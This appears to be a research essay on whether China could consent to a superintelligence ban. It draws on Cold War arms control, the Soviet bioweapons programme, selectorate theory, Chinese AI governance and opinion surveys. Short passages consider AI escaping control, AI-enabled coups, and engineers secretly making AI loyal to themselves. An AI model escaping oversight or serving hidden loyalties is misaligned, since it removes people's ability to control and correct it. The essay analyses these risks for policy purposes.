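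*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) offers a third explanation: the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition. Over the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, according to CIA estimates that were probably too favourable to the Soviet Union. Brooks and Wohlforth also draw evidence from hardliners, who should have fought the change if it had been driven by new ideas they rejected. Yet Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose NATO and had to keep reducing its weapons.

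The scientists' influence is easiest to see in decisions such as letting American seismologists set up instruments beside a Soviet nuclear test site. Economic decline explains why Soviet leaders wanted to spend less on weapons, but not why they allowed this. Gorbachev's own willingness to take risks also mattered. Savranskaya and Blanton show that his 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons came from the Soviet General Staff rather than from his reformist advisers, and that he then went much further than the generals had intended.

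Wittner gives Western protesters more of the credit. In 1983, as demonstrations spread, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might visit Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev later said that he had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations into his thinking, though he was speaking to an American newspaper and had reason to be polite.

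None of these explanations gives the Soviet public much of a role. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Dissident Taken to Psychiatric Hospital* reported that in February 1986, during the test moratorium, the authorities sent another member of the Moscow Group for Establishing Trust to a psychiatric hospital. The group had written an open letter to Velikhov, the man best placed to help it. Gorbachev was willing to listen to physicists about nuclear weapons while his police were still locking up citizens who raised the subject.

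### Biological weapons

The freeze and Euromissile campaigns are an imperfect test of the asymmetry objection because the protesters never got their governments to stop the arms buildup. Biological weapons are a better test in that respect, because one side did stop its program.

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. Public pressure played some part. The year before, nerve gas from a test site in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, which embarrassed the army, and Congress had begun asking about the whole chemical and biological programme. But Nixon's advisers also thought that germs were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing such weapons. The convention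 included no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government cheated almost from the start. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how the government expanded its programme in the 1970s behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and no Soviet newspaper could investigate. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

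The asymmetry objection predicts this outcome, in which one side gave up a weapon while the other signed a treaty and secretly built more. The case also shows the limits of trusting scientists with access to the leadership. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who like Velikhov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was one of the secret programme's main promoters. A 1972 Soviet assessment, quoted in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023), listed the treaty among the achievements of Pugwash, the best-known series of meetings between Soviet and Western scientists.

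Mutual suspicion made the cheating worse. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States also had a secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991. The American renunciation was genuine, but without inspections it did not reassure Soviet weapons officials like Alibek, who most needed reassurance.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

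Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but equipment for growing anthrax looks much like equipment for making vaccines. AI is somewhere in between, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or serving customers. If one side halted, the other might secretly continue, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, unless inspectors could get inside.

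The economic comparison is less encouraging. Evangelista points out that the Soviet economy was smaller than the American economy and falling further behind, whereas China's has been growing relative to the American economy. Missiles were also a pure expense, while advanced AI is expected to make money. A Chinese leader would therefore have much less financial reason to accept limits than Gorbachev did. Evangelista also doubts that meetings between Chinese and American scientists would have the same effect, because contacts between the two countries are now too common to be special.

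The two superpowers also had roughly equal nuclear forces. Each had thousands of warheads, so even if voters were wrong about a few hundred missiles in Europe, their mistake would not have decided the Cold War. The secret Soviet germ programme did not give Moscow control over the West either, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Those weapons might also protect a democracy that had chosen not to build superintelligence, unless superintelligence could disable them. In that case, the democracy would have given up the one technology that might have protected it.

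## Whose agreement does an authoritarian leader need?

Other Communist officials could remove a Soviet leader, though ordinary citizens could not. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, then the Party's top decision-making body, tried to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev, who survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee. In October 1964 both bodies turned against him and he had to retire.

So even an authoritarian leader needs some people's agreement. Under a loose reading of the buy-in condition, their agreement would count as the public's. It would then matter who these people are and whether they would want superintelligence.

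### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is a large share of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate is some or all of the party's members, and the winning coalition is usually a small group of powerful people. In Saudi Arabia, the people with a say are the royal family, according to a talk in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*.

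Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) had already set out the mathematics in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. In their model, a leader has a fixed budget to spend on private or public goods and keeps whatever is left. Private goods, such as contracts, jobs and bribes, go only to supporters, while public goods, such as national defence, benefit everyone. A challenger makes a rival offer, and the leader loses power if too many supporters accept it.

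Suppose a leader has 1,000 units to spend, either on private rewards for the winning coalition or on a public good worth 2 to every resident. In a coalition of 100, each supporter would get 10 in private rewards and so prefers them to the public good. Both options are worth 2 to each supporter when the coalition has 500 members, and above that size supporters prefer the public good. With 10,000 members, for example, private rewards would come to only 0.1 each. In the full model, leaders provide a mixture, and the share of public goods rises with the coalition's size, *W*.

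In the model, supporters' loyalty depends on *W*/*S*, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. A challenger can promise supporters the whole budget if they defect, but after winning will build a permanent coalition out of personal favourites. Supporters can't know in advance whether they will be included, and their chance is *W*/*S*. When the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, a defector will therefore usually get one big payment and then nothing.

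It is possible to put a price on this loyalty. Assume that the leader offers only private rewards, and that supporters value a reward next year at a fraction *δ* of the same reward today. A loyal supporter receives a share of the leader's annual spending, *m*, every year. A defector receives a share of the whole budget, *R*, once, and afterwards has only a *W*/*S* chance of the regular share. The leader has to make loyalty at least as attractive, which requires

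*m* = *R*(1 − *δ*) / (1 − *δW*/*S*).

With a budget of 1,000 and *δ* at 0.9, a leader whose supporters have almost no chance of joining the next coalition needs to spend only about 100 a year. If they have an even chance, the leader needs to spend 182. This helps explain why autocrats stay in office longer than democratic leaders, about twice as long according to the Independent Institute's review of the 2003 book.

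### What a small coalition would want from superintelligence

Safety is a public good because keeping a superintelligence under control protects everyone, including people who contributed nothing to the effort. The theory therefore predicts that an authoritarian leader will neglect safety and give supporters contracts and subsidies instead. But a superintelligence that escaped control could kill the supporters too, or at least end their privileges, which should make them cautious.

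The same numbers can show which effect is stronger. Suppose each supporter values avoiding a disaster at 2,000 units, and a safety programme would use the whole budget of 1,000 units. In a coalition of 100, each supporter gives up 10 units, so the programme is worth having only if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. In a coalition of 10,000, each gives up 0.1 units, and the threshold falls to 0.005 percentage points. A small coalition would therefore act on a large danger but ignore a small one that a democracy might pay to remove. But powerful people may have more to lose. If they value avoiding disaster at 20,000 units each, the threshold for the coalition of 100 is 0.05 percentage points.

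Supporters also have to believe in the danger. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up those responsible. Anyone who expects these measures to work will see little point in an expensive safety programme.

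A coalition that fears disaster would still be a poor substitute for the public, because people may object to superintelligence for reasons unrelated to extinction. Senior officials would probably keep their jobs if AI replaced most office workers, and they might welcome better surveillance.

### Who decides on AI in China?

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* mapped the organisations involved on the Chinese side. Sheehan warned that parts of the map were informed speculation, since outsiders can rarely see the internal politics. The last column below adds a rough guess at where each organisation would fit in selectorate theory.

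| Who | Role in AI | Likely place in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee | Set the direction and approve major policies | The leader and probably part of *W* |
| The rest of the Politburo | Some members oversee ministries, such as He Lifeng on economic policy | In *S*, and some of them in *W* |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding rules, and runs compulsory tests of models before release | Its head is in *S* |
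| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates the ministries and leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | Its head is in *S* |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on long-term science and funds major projects | Its minister is in *S* |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses and helps to set standards | Its minister is in *S* |
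| Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Build the models | Outside *W*, though some staff may be Party members |

Almost all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC. In May 2026, for example, the consultancy Trivium China reported that the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry had jointly issued opinions on AI agents. But Sheehan writes that "the real political power lies with the Party", which controls these bodies through its own commissions and committees. The CAC, for instance, serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

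An agency can influence AI policy without influencing who leads China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the Ministry of Science and Technology as the key agency for AI from 2017 to early 2020. The ministry has since lost much of its role in regulation to the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, with no obvious effect on Xi's position. Even a minister who knows more about superintelligence than anyone in the Politburo may be easy to replace.

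Scholars disagree about how large China's selectorate is. If it includes every Communist Party member, it has about 100 million people, nearly all of whom have no real say in choosing the leader. The political scientist Susan Shirk instead focuses on the Central Committee, which has a few hundred members and formally elects the Politburo. She calls the committee's relationship with the top leaders "reciprocal accountability", because the leaders appoint the officials who sit on the committee and then answer to them to some extent. Her critics say she overlooks retired leaders and the army.

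The winning coalition is even harder to identify, because no document lists its members. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a Politburo member and one of the army's highest-ranking generals. Evidently Xi did not need his support. Theorists can say that *W* in China is small, but they can't say whether it is 10 people or 500. They also don't know whether any of those people worry about AI.

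China's AI companies depend on the leadership more than the leadership depends on them. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, private and partly private firms must follow the state's priorities to get its support. DeepSeek's founder may want to build AGI, but he can't remove a leader who decides against it.

Analysts disagree about whether China's leadership wants AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that it is now a top priority. He cites Politburo study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025, and many local programmes, including a Beijing institute that has worked on general AI since 2020. Sheehan, by contrast, thinks Xi cares mainly about industrial uses. Johnson's evidence is stronger for local governments than for the top leadership. He acknowledges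 that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and describes the 2025 session as only a "tacit endorsement" of it.

The local programmes resemble private goods. When Anhui province held a national competition for uses of general AI, over 300 teams took part, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they moved to the province. Officials and companies with a share in such programmes have a reason to oppose a ban, whatever they think of the risks.

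### Does the theory fit the evidence?

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in the statistics of the 2003 book. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether good policies come from the size of the coalition or from something else about democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tried to control for democracy, but their control variable was only the part of a country's democracy score that *W* and *S* could not predict. Any effect that coalition size and democracy shared therefore counted as an effect of coalition size, just as if they had left democracy out.

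When Clarke and Stone used the actual democracy scores, 33 of the book's 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The book had estimated that people in countries with the largest coalitions live almost 13.5 years longer than people in those with the smallest, and this estimate was more than four times too high.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests without the mistake, and coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did. The general pattern may well be real, but the measure of coalition size is crude. In the 2003 data, *W* could take only five values, which is too few to show much about differences between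 authoritarian states.

That limitation matters a great deal for China. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) points out that China, Vietnam and North Korea have the same scores in the data for almost the whole period. The theory therefore predicts that all three will look like North Korea, where a narrow elite lives well and everyone else gets little. Instead, China combined repression with rapid growth, better schools and a large fall in poverty.

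Gallagher and Hanson think the theory goes wrong partly because it assumes all supporters want the same things. After 1978 Deng Xiaoping changed China's economic policy without making the coalition much larger. He gave more power to provincial officials who benefited from reform, and they supported more of it. If Gallagher and Hanson are right, who is in Xi's coalition will affect AI policy more than how large it is. A coalition full of security officials might be more worried about losing control of AI than one full of provincial leaders with technology companies to promote.

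The theory also neglected people outside the selectorate, who might revolt. Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state enterprises laid off more than 30 million workers. The government expanded welfare payments and often gave strikers their back wages, but arrested the organisers. The government's fear of unrest gave workers some influence, although they had no say in choosing the leader.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the threat of revolution to the model, but they still treated public goods as a single bundle, so a ruler in the model can't build more schools without also allowing a freer press. In an article for Foreign Affairs, Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs dropped this assumption. They argued that successful autocrats provide schools and roads but hold back the goods that help opponents organise, such as press freedom and political rights. Their account describes China much better,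 though Gallagher and Hanson note that the article does not mention selectorates or winning coalitions. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson concluded that selectorate theory is "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule", partly because formal rules for replacing a leader often don't exist or matter little.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's distinction is more useful for AI than the original theory. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour does not help the opposition, so an autocrat can safely provide it. Newspapers free to report a laboratory's accidents would help the opposition. On this view, we should expect China to develop competent safety testing inside the state and keep the results from the public. That would do more to meet the scientific condition than the buy-in condition.

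### How China came round on climate change

A stable climate is a public good for the whole world, so the leader of a small coalition would be expected to neglect it. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders nevertheless came to believe climate change was dangerous and acted on that belief.

China was a founding member of the United Nations' climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on its emissions. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to slow the country's development. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China. Their 2006 report found that worsening droughts already threatened the food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan. Public denial of climate change then stopped, possibly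 because of censorship.

Chan thinks that AI safety could follow the same course if Chinese leaders come to see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He says they don't currently believe that superintelligence is close, but they wouldn't have to. There are some early signs of a change. Sheehan writes that the CAC spent most of the past five years on the political content of AI output, but has widened its attention over the last two. Two bodies under the CAC published the 2025 edition of China's AI safety governance framework, which already covered loss of human control, and officials have used the framework to plan technical standards.

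The climate case counts against the simplest version of selectorate theory, but perhaps not against a version that allows for unrest and the interests of particular supporters. Food shortages can threaten any government, and clean technology brought factories and contracts to many provinces. Chan accepts that China also wanted to import less oil and gas, but argues that this can't explain its efforts to move away from coal, which it has plenty of. That move is far from complete, since China still burns more than half of the world's coal.

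China's leaders may do less about superintelligence than they did about climate change. The Chinese report came eighteen years after the climate panel was founded, and the new plan came five years after that. AI may not allow as much time, since China is only four to eight months behind the American frontier. Even after Beijing came to see climate change as its own problem, it did not accept other countries' terms. In 2007, a year after the report, President Hu Jintao was still saying that developed countries should cut emissions first. China could also make money by selling solar panels, whereas a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up something that many officials expect to be profitable. The parallel with climate change works better for safety testing, which China can introduce at its own pace, than for a ban.

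In Chan's account, the change began with government agencies and the research they commissioned, and the public played almost no part. The Chinese government might well become as worried about superintelligence as it is about the climate, and restrain its laboratories, without consulting Chinese citizens.

### Would AI let a ruler need fewer people?

All of this assumes that a leader will keep needing supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end that need. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, but if enough of them had joined him, the leadership would have had to back down. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might never refuse an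 order.

In the earlier example, a leader with 500 supporters was barely willing to provide a public good worth 2 to everyone. If AI reduced the number of supporters to 50, each one's private reward would rise to 20, and the leader would no longer provide the public good. Ordinary people would also lose influence. In the original model, people outside the selectorate can affect the leader only by working less, which reduces tax revenue. A state that earned most of its income from AI could ignore that loss.

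A smaller coalition might not be safer for the ruler, because somebody has to run the AI. Suppose a ruler needs 50 engineers and only 100 people in the country have the skills. An engineer who defects then has an even chance of a place under the next leader, and by the formula above the price of loyalty rises from about 100 to 182. Engineers might also secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. Dictators have long wanted capable deputies but feared being replaced by them. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and his co-authors find that rulers share less power when the rewards of holding it are large. Superintelligence would make those rewards enormous, so a ruler might trust almost nobody and lose anyone willing to report that the system was behaving strangely.

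The AI itself might not obey the leader. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is beginning to escape the control of every kind of state, and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable". He compares it to a financial crash or air pollution, which even the most powerful autocrat cannot stop at the border. China might still be able to control an AI system on its own territory, where it can cut off the electricity. But a government that had replaced its officials and soldiers with AI could not switch the system off without losing its ability to govern.

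Supporters who saw this coming would also have reason to act early. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance each year that AI would make them unnecessary, whoever was in charge. They would then value future rewards less, with *δ* falling from 0.9 to 0.63, and the leader would have to spend about 370 a year instead of 100 to keep them loyal. They might even prefer a ban on superintelligence to any payment. But they would have to organise before the system worked, and in a state with a low *W*/*S* the first to object would be easy to replace.

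## Can surveys show what people in China think about AI?

A government that wanted to build superintelligence without holding a vote could point to opinion polls. China's leaders could cite many, because people in China are among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a September video from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Other surveys have produced even higher figures. But people who like AI may not support superintelligence, and some may not tell a stranger about their doubts.

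### The main figures

The highest figures come from two companies that poll in many countries. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025 and supplied its Chinese data separately for Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the magazine Asterisk's summary, more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI. The public relations firm Edelman (2025) polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries and found that 87% in China trusted AI.

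Xinhua did not give a source for its 69%. The figure probably comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries conducted with the accountancy firm KPMG. *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a New York Times article that gives the same percentage from that survey. If this is the source, Xinhua's "recent survey" was about 20 months old.

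*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports a smaller survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. These students may one day run the country's ministries and laboratories.

| Survey | Fieldwork | What respondents endorsed | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March to April 2025 | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% |
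| Edelman | October 2025 | Trust in AI | 87% | 32% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% of students | Not surveyed |

The questions from Ipsos and from Gillespie and colleagues look almost identical, but the Chinese results differ by more than 15 points. The wording probably explains much of this difference. "Drawbacks" of products and services suggests faults in things people already use, while "risks" can include disasters that haven't happened yet. Americans were also less positive when the question mentioned risks, so the lower Chinese figure can be explained without anything specific to China.

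Trust is an even vaguer term, since a person who trusts AI might mean that chatbots give correct answers, that the companies behind them are honest, or that the technology will be good for the country. Edelman's own results are also hard to reconcile. Its *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) puts trust in AI at 72% in China, compared with 87% in the October poll, while both put it at 32% in the United States. The gap in the Chinese figures is much larger than the October poll's margin of error of 3.1 points. A steady rise in trust would not explain it, because Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* reports that the Chinese figure had risen by 9 points since November 2023, which means it was already 78% then. Either trust fell and then jumped, or the two surveys differed in their questions or respondents.

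All of these surveys also reached people online, which leaves out many older and rural Chinese. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarizes the 47-country survey's results for China, reports that 93% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work. That is hard to believe of a workforce with so many builders, couriers and factory workers. Stanford HAI warns that such samples can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, but adds that the differences between countries in this survey remain after controlling for age and education. A more representative sample would therefore probably lower the Chinese figures without removing the gap with America.

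The figures may also be out of date. Ipsos (2026) found that people in 17 of 28 countries were less likely than the year before to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

### An experiment in seven countries

Some of the enthusiasm may come from how people use rating scales. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to rate proposals for regulating AI from 1 to 7. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, including proposals with opposite aims. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to national habits in answering surveys. Someone who tends to agree with whatever a pollster suggests will agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but might also have agreed that it has more drawbacks than benefits.

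Their main method, a conjoint experiment, avoids this problem because respondents have to choose between two invented policies whose features vary at random. Each policy had three features:

- It aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

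In one pair, a respondent might choose between national rules written by a government to promote safety and international rules written by companies to encourage innovation. Researchers can't tell much from a single choice, since the respondent might have cared about any of the three features. But over thousands of choices the other features balance out, and researchers can calculate how much more often people pick a policy when it promises safety instead of innovation.

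The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 people in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. The rest were in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent judged nine pairs of policies: three about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare.

Before the experiment, respondents said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The Chinese average was 5.59 out of 7, the highest of the seven countries, with Britain at 5.54 and the United States at 5.40. In the experiment, Chinese respondents preferred government authorities to technology firms by a wider margin than people in any other country. They also preferred national rules to international ones, especially for warfare. Americans had no clear preference between the two, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules.

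Across all seven countries, a policy was 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference between safety and innovation, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The Chinese preference for safety was statistically significant without the weights that Dynata used to correct the sample. It would therefore be wrong to say that people in China don't care about safety, though they seem to favour it less strongly than Germans, Britons or Americans.

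The sample may also understate their preference. Across the seven countries, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among respondents with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these. In the Chinese sample, 46% had a high level of education. No respondent in that sample had a weight below 0.75, so highly educated people still made up at least 35% of the weighted sample (0.75 × 46%). In China's 2020 census, about a fifth of adults had been to college. A sample with more farmers and manual workers might have favoured safety more clearly.

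The preference for national rules is awkward for supporters of a global ban, because it suggests that many Chinese people want AI regulated, but by Beijing. Beijing wants this too, so respondents could also be giving the answer they know is politically safe.

### How to ask a dangerous question

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for stating a view you don't hold because your real one seems dangerous or unwelcome. He used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until just before they collapsed in 1989. Many people had opposed them privately, but each saw only the public loyalty of everyone else.

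A list experiment estimates support for a sensitive statement without any respondent revealing a personal answer. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and each person says how many are true, but not which. The second group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government".

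If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second group's is 2.6, the extra statement added 0.6, so about 60% of people accept it. If 90% say they accept it when asked directly, about 30% of respondents appear to be hiding their real opinion. Nobody can tell what a person who answers "two" thinks of the government. The protection fails for someone who accepts all four statements or none of them, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people would accept them all.

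Political scientists at the University of Southern California used this method in two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people in each. When they asked directly in June, 94% of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% said the government worked for the people, and 86% said China's system of government was best for the country. The list experiments put support for Xi at 65% to 70%, agreement that the government worked for the people at about 65%, and support for the system at just over 50%. On average, people had overstated their support by 25 to 29 points. When asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest said fear was the reason, but the list experiments suggested that fear kept about 40% of respondents from protesting.

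The researchers treat even the lower figures as upper limits, because people who worry about surveillance may not trust a list either. As evidence, they point out that respondents were more willing to withhold support when the question asked about the political system and did not name Xi. But some people may simply like Xi more than the system.

Other researchers have found less concealment. Wenfang Tang found none using list experiments in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey, though some of his harmless statements were easy to check, such as whether a person attended a sports match every week. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang estimated that Chinese people overstate their trust in local and central government by 5 to 14 points. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 21 studies of authoritarian governments and found an average overstatement of 14 points.

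The method can also exaggerate concealment. People may count less carefully when a list is longer, which lowers the average in the second group even if the extra statement is harmless. Suppose researchers add a statement that is true of everyone, and the average rises by 0.85 instead of 1. The longer list alone has produced 15 percentage points of apparent concealment. In 2015, Timothy Frye and his colleagues found that Vladimir Putin's popularity was mostly genuine. They later found a larger gap between direct questions and lists, but warned in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023) that this problem might account for some of the gap.

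List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 2 or 3 for a direct question to the same people. This makes it hard to tell whether concealment in China is closer to 10 points or 30. Either way, the support of over 90% that the Party receives in direct questions is too high to take at face value.

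### Would people hide their doubts about AI?

If fear led Chinese people to overstate their enthusiasm for AI by 29 points, the top of the range for the Party, Edelman's figure would fall from 87% to 58%, still far above the American 32%. The figure from Gillespie and colleagues would fall from 69% to 40%, only 5 points above the American one. Fear on this scale could therefore explain about half of the difference between the two countries in Edelman's survey and most of it in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues.

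The real effect is probably smaller, because criticising a chatbot is much less dangerous than criticising Xi. The students in Corvino and Li's survey were willing to give some awkward answers. More of them chose surveillance and loss of privacy as their main concern about AI than chose any other risk, even though their government is a leading user of AI for surveillance. They also had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and WeChat accounts are tied to people's real identities.

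Indonesia is another reason to think much of the enthusiasm is genuine. In the Ipsos data that Stanford HAI published, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI. Indonesians elect their president and can complain about technology without much risk, so survey results like China's can occur without fear of the state.

But questions about policy are more dangerous than questions about products. Corvino and Li called two of their own questions politically sensitive, one on whether the Chinese government should regulate AI and the other on cooperation with the United States. 85% of students agreed that the government should regulate AI, which is also the government's position. That does not prove they were being careful, since 82% of Americans also supported regulation in a 2022 poll. Pollsters are careful too, and Edelman did not ask about political leanings in China,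 according to a note in *The Trust Report*. Foreign organisations must also conduct surveys there through a licensed agency, and officials have to approve the questionnaire.

Superintelligence is still obscure enough that most people in China could probably give an honest opinion on it. That would change if the leadership announced that China was going to build it. Anyone who then told a pollster that the work should stop would be opposing a Party decision, and the 2020 surveys suggest that many people would avoid doing so. Researchers could check this by running list experiments about superintelligence before and after any such announcement, though they would need permission for both.

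### Every bus is the last bus

Surveys can mislead even when people answer honestly. The essay in Asterisk argues that Chinese enthusiasm for AI may partly reflect a fear of being left behind, which most polls can't distinguish from hope.

The fear goes back to the closure of state enterprises in the late 1990s. In Tiexi, an industrial district in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They often also lost their housing, medical care and pensions, which their employers had provided. At the same time, people on the south-east coast were getting rich. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and many people concluded that those who failed to adapt had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join every new trend because they think there won't be another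 chance.

English was one such opportunity, and around the turn of the century tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases together. Computer programming came later. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 retirees and office workers queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, despite repeated government warnings about its security.

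A person in one of those queues would probably tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. They might mean it and still wish that AI had never been invented. The essay cites surveys in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI while 49% expected it to replace jobs.

This is one of several interpretations. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese*, starts from the different economic outlooks and job prospects of young people in the two countries. Xinhua credits practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change, while the New York Times points to how each country has introduced the technology and how leaders have talked about it. Many people also find AI useful. In the Ipsos data, 78% of Chinese respondents expected it to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Fewer than half said AI products made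 them nervous, fewer than one would expect if fear were the main cause. But someone who isn't nervous about the products can still fear being the only person who can't use them.

The "last bus" argument matters for the buy-in condition because people who go along with AI for fear of being left behind have not agreed to the direction it is taking. Pollsters could find out how common this is by asking people whether they would prefer AI to develop more slowly for everyone, so that nobody fell behind by waiting.

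### Questions about a pause

Corvino and Li asked students whether they would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. About 35% said yes, 43% said no, and the rest were neutral or unsure. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023, around 60% were in favour. The pause would have applied to every country, so a wish to keep up with the United States can't fully explain the students' reluctance, unless they expected the Americans to break the agreement.

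Because 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm and 35% wanted to pause it, at least 15% must have held both views. A government that took the 80% as support for going ahead would therefore be counting some people who wanted a pause.

The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, also asked people in China about a pause. It found that 27% supported a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and under 6% supported a pause in all research on large models. But 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services. People who are reluctant to stop AI may still accept strict conditions on it, and the buy-in condition could be presented either as a halt or as a strict condition.

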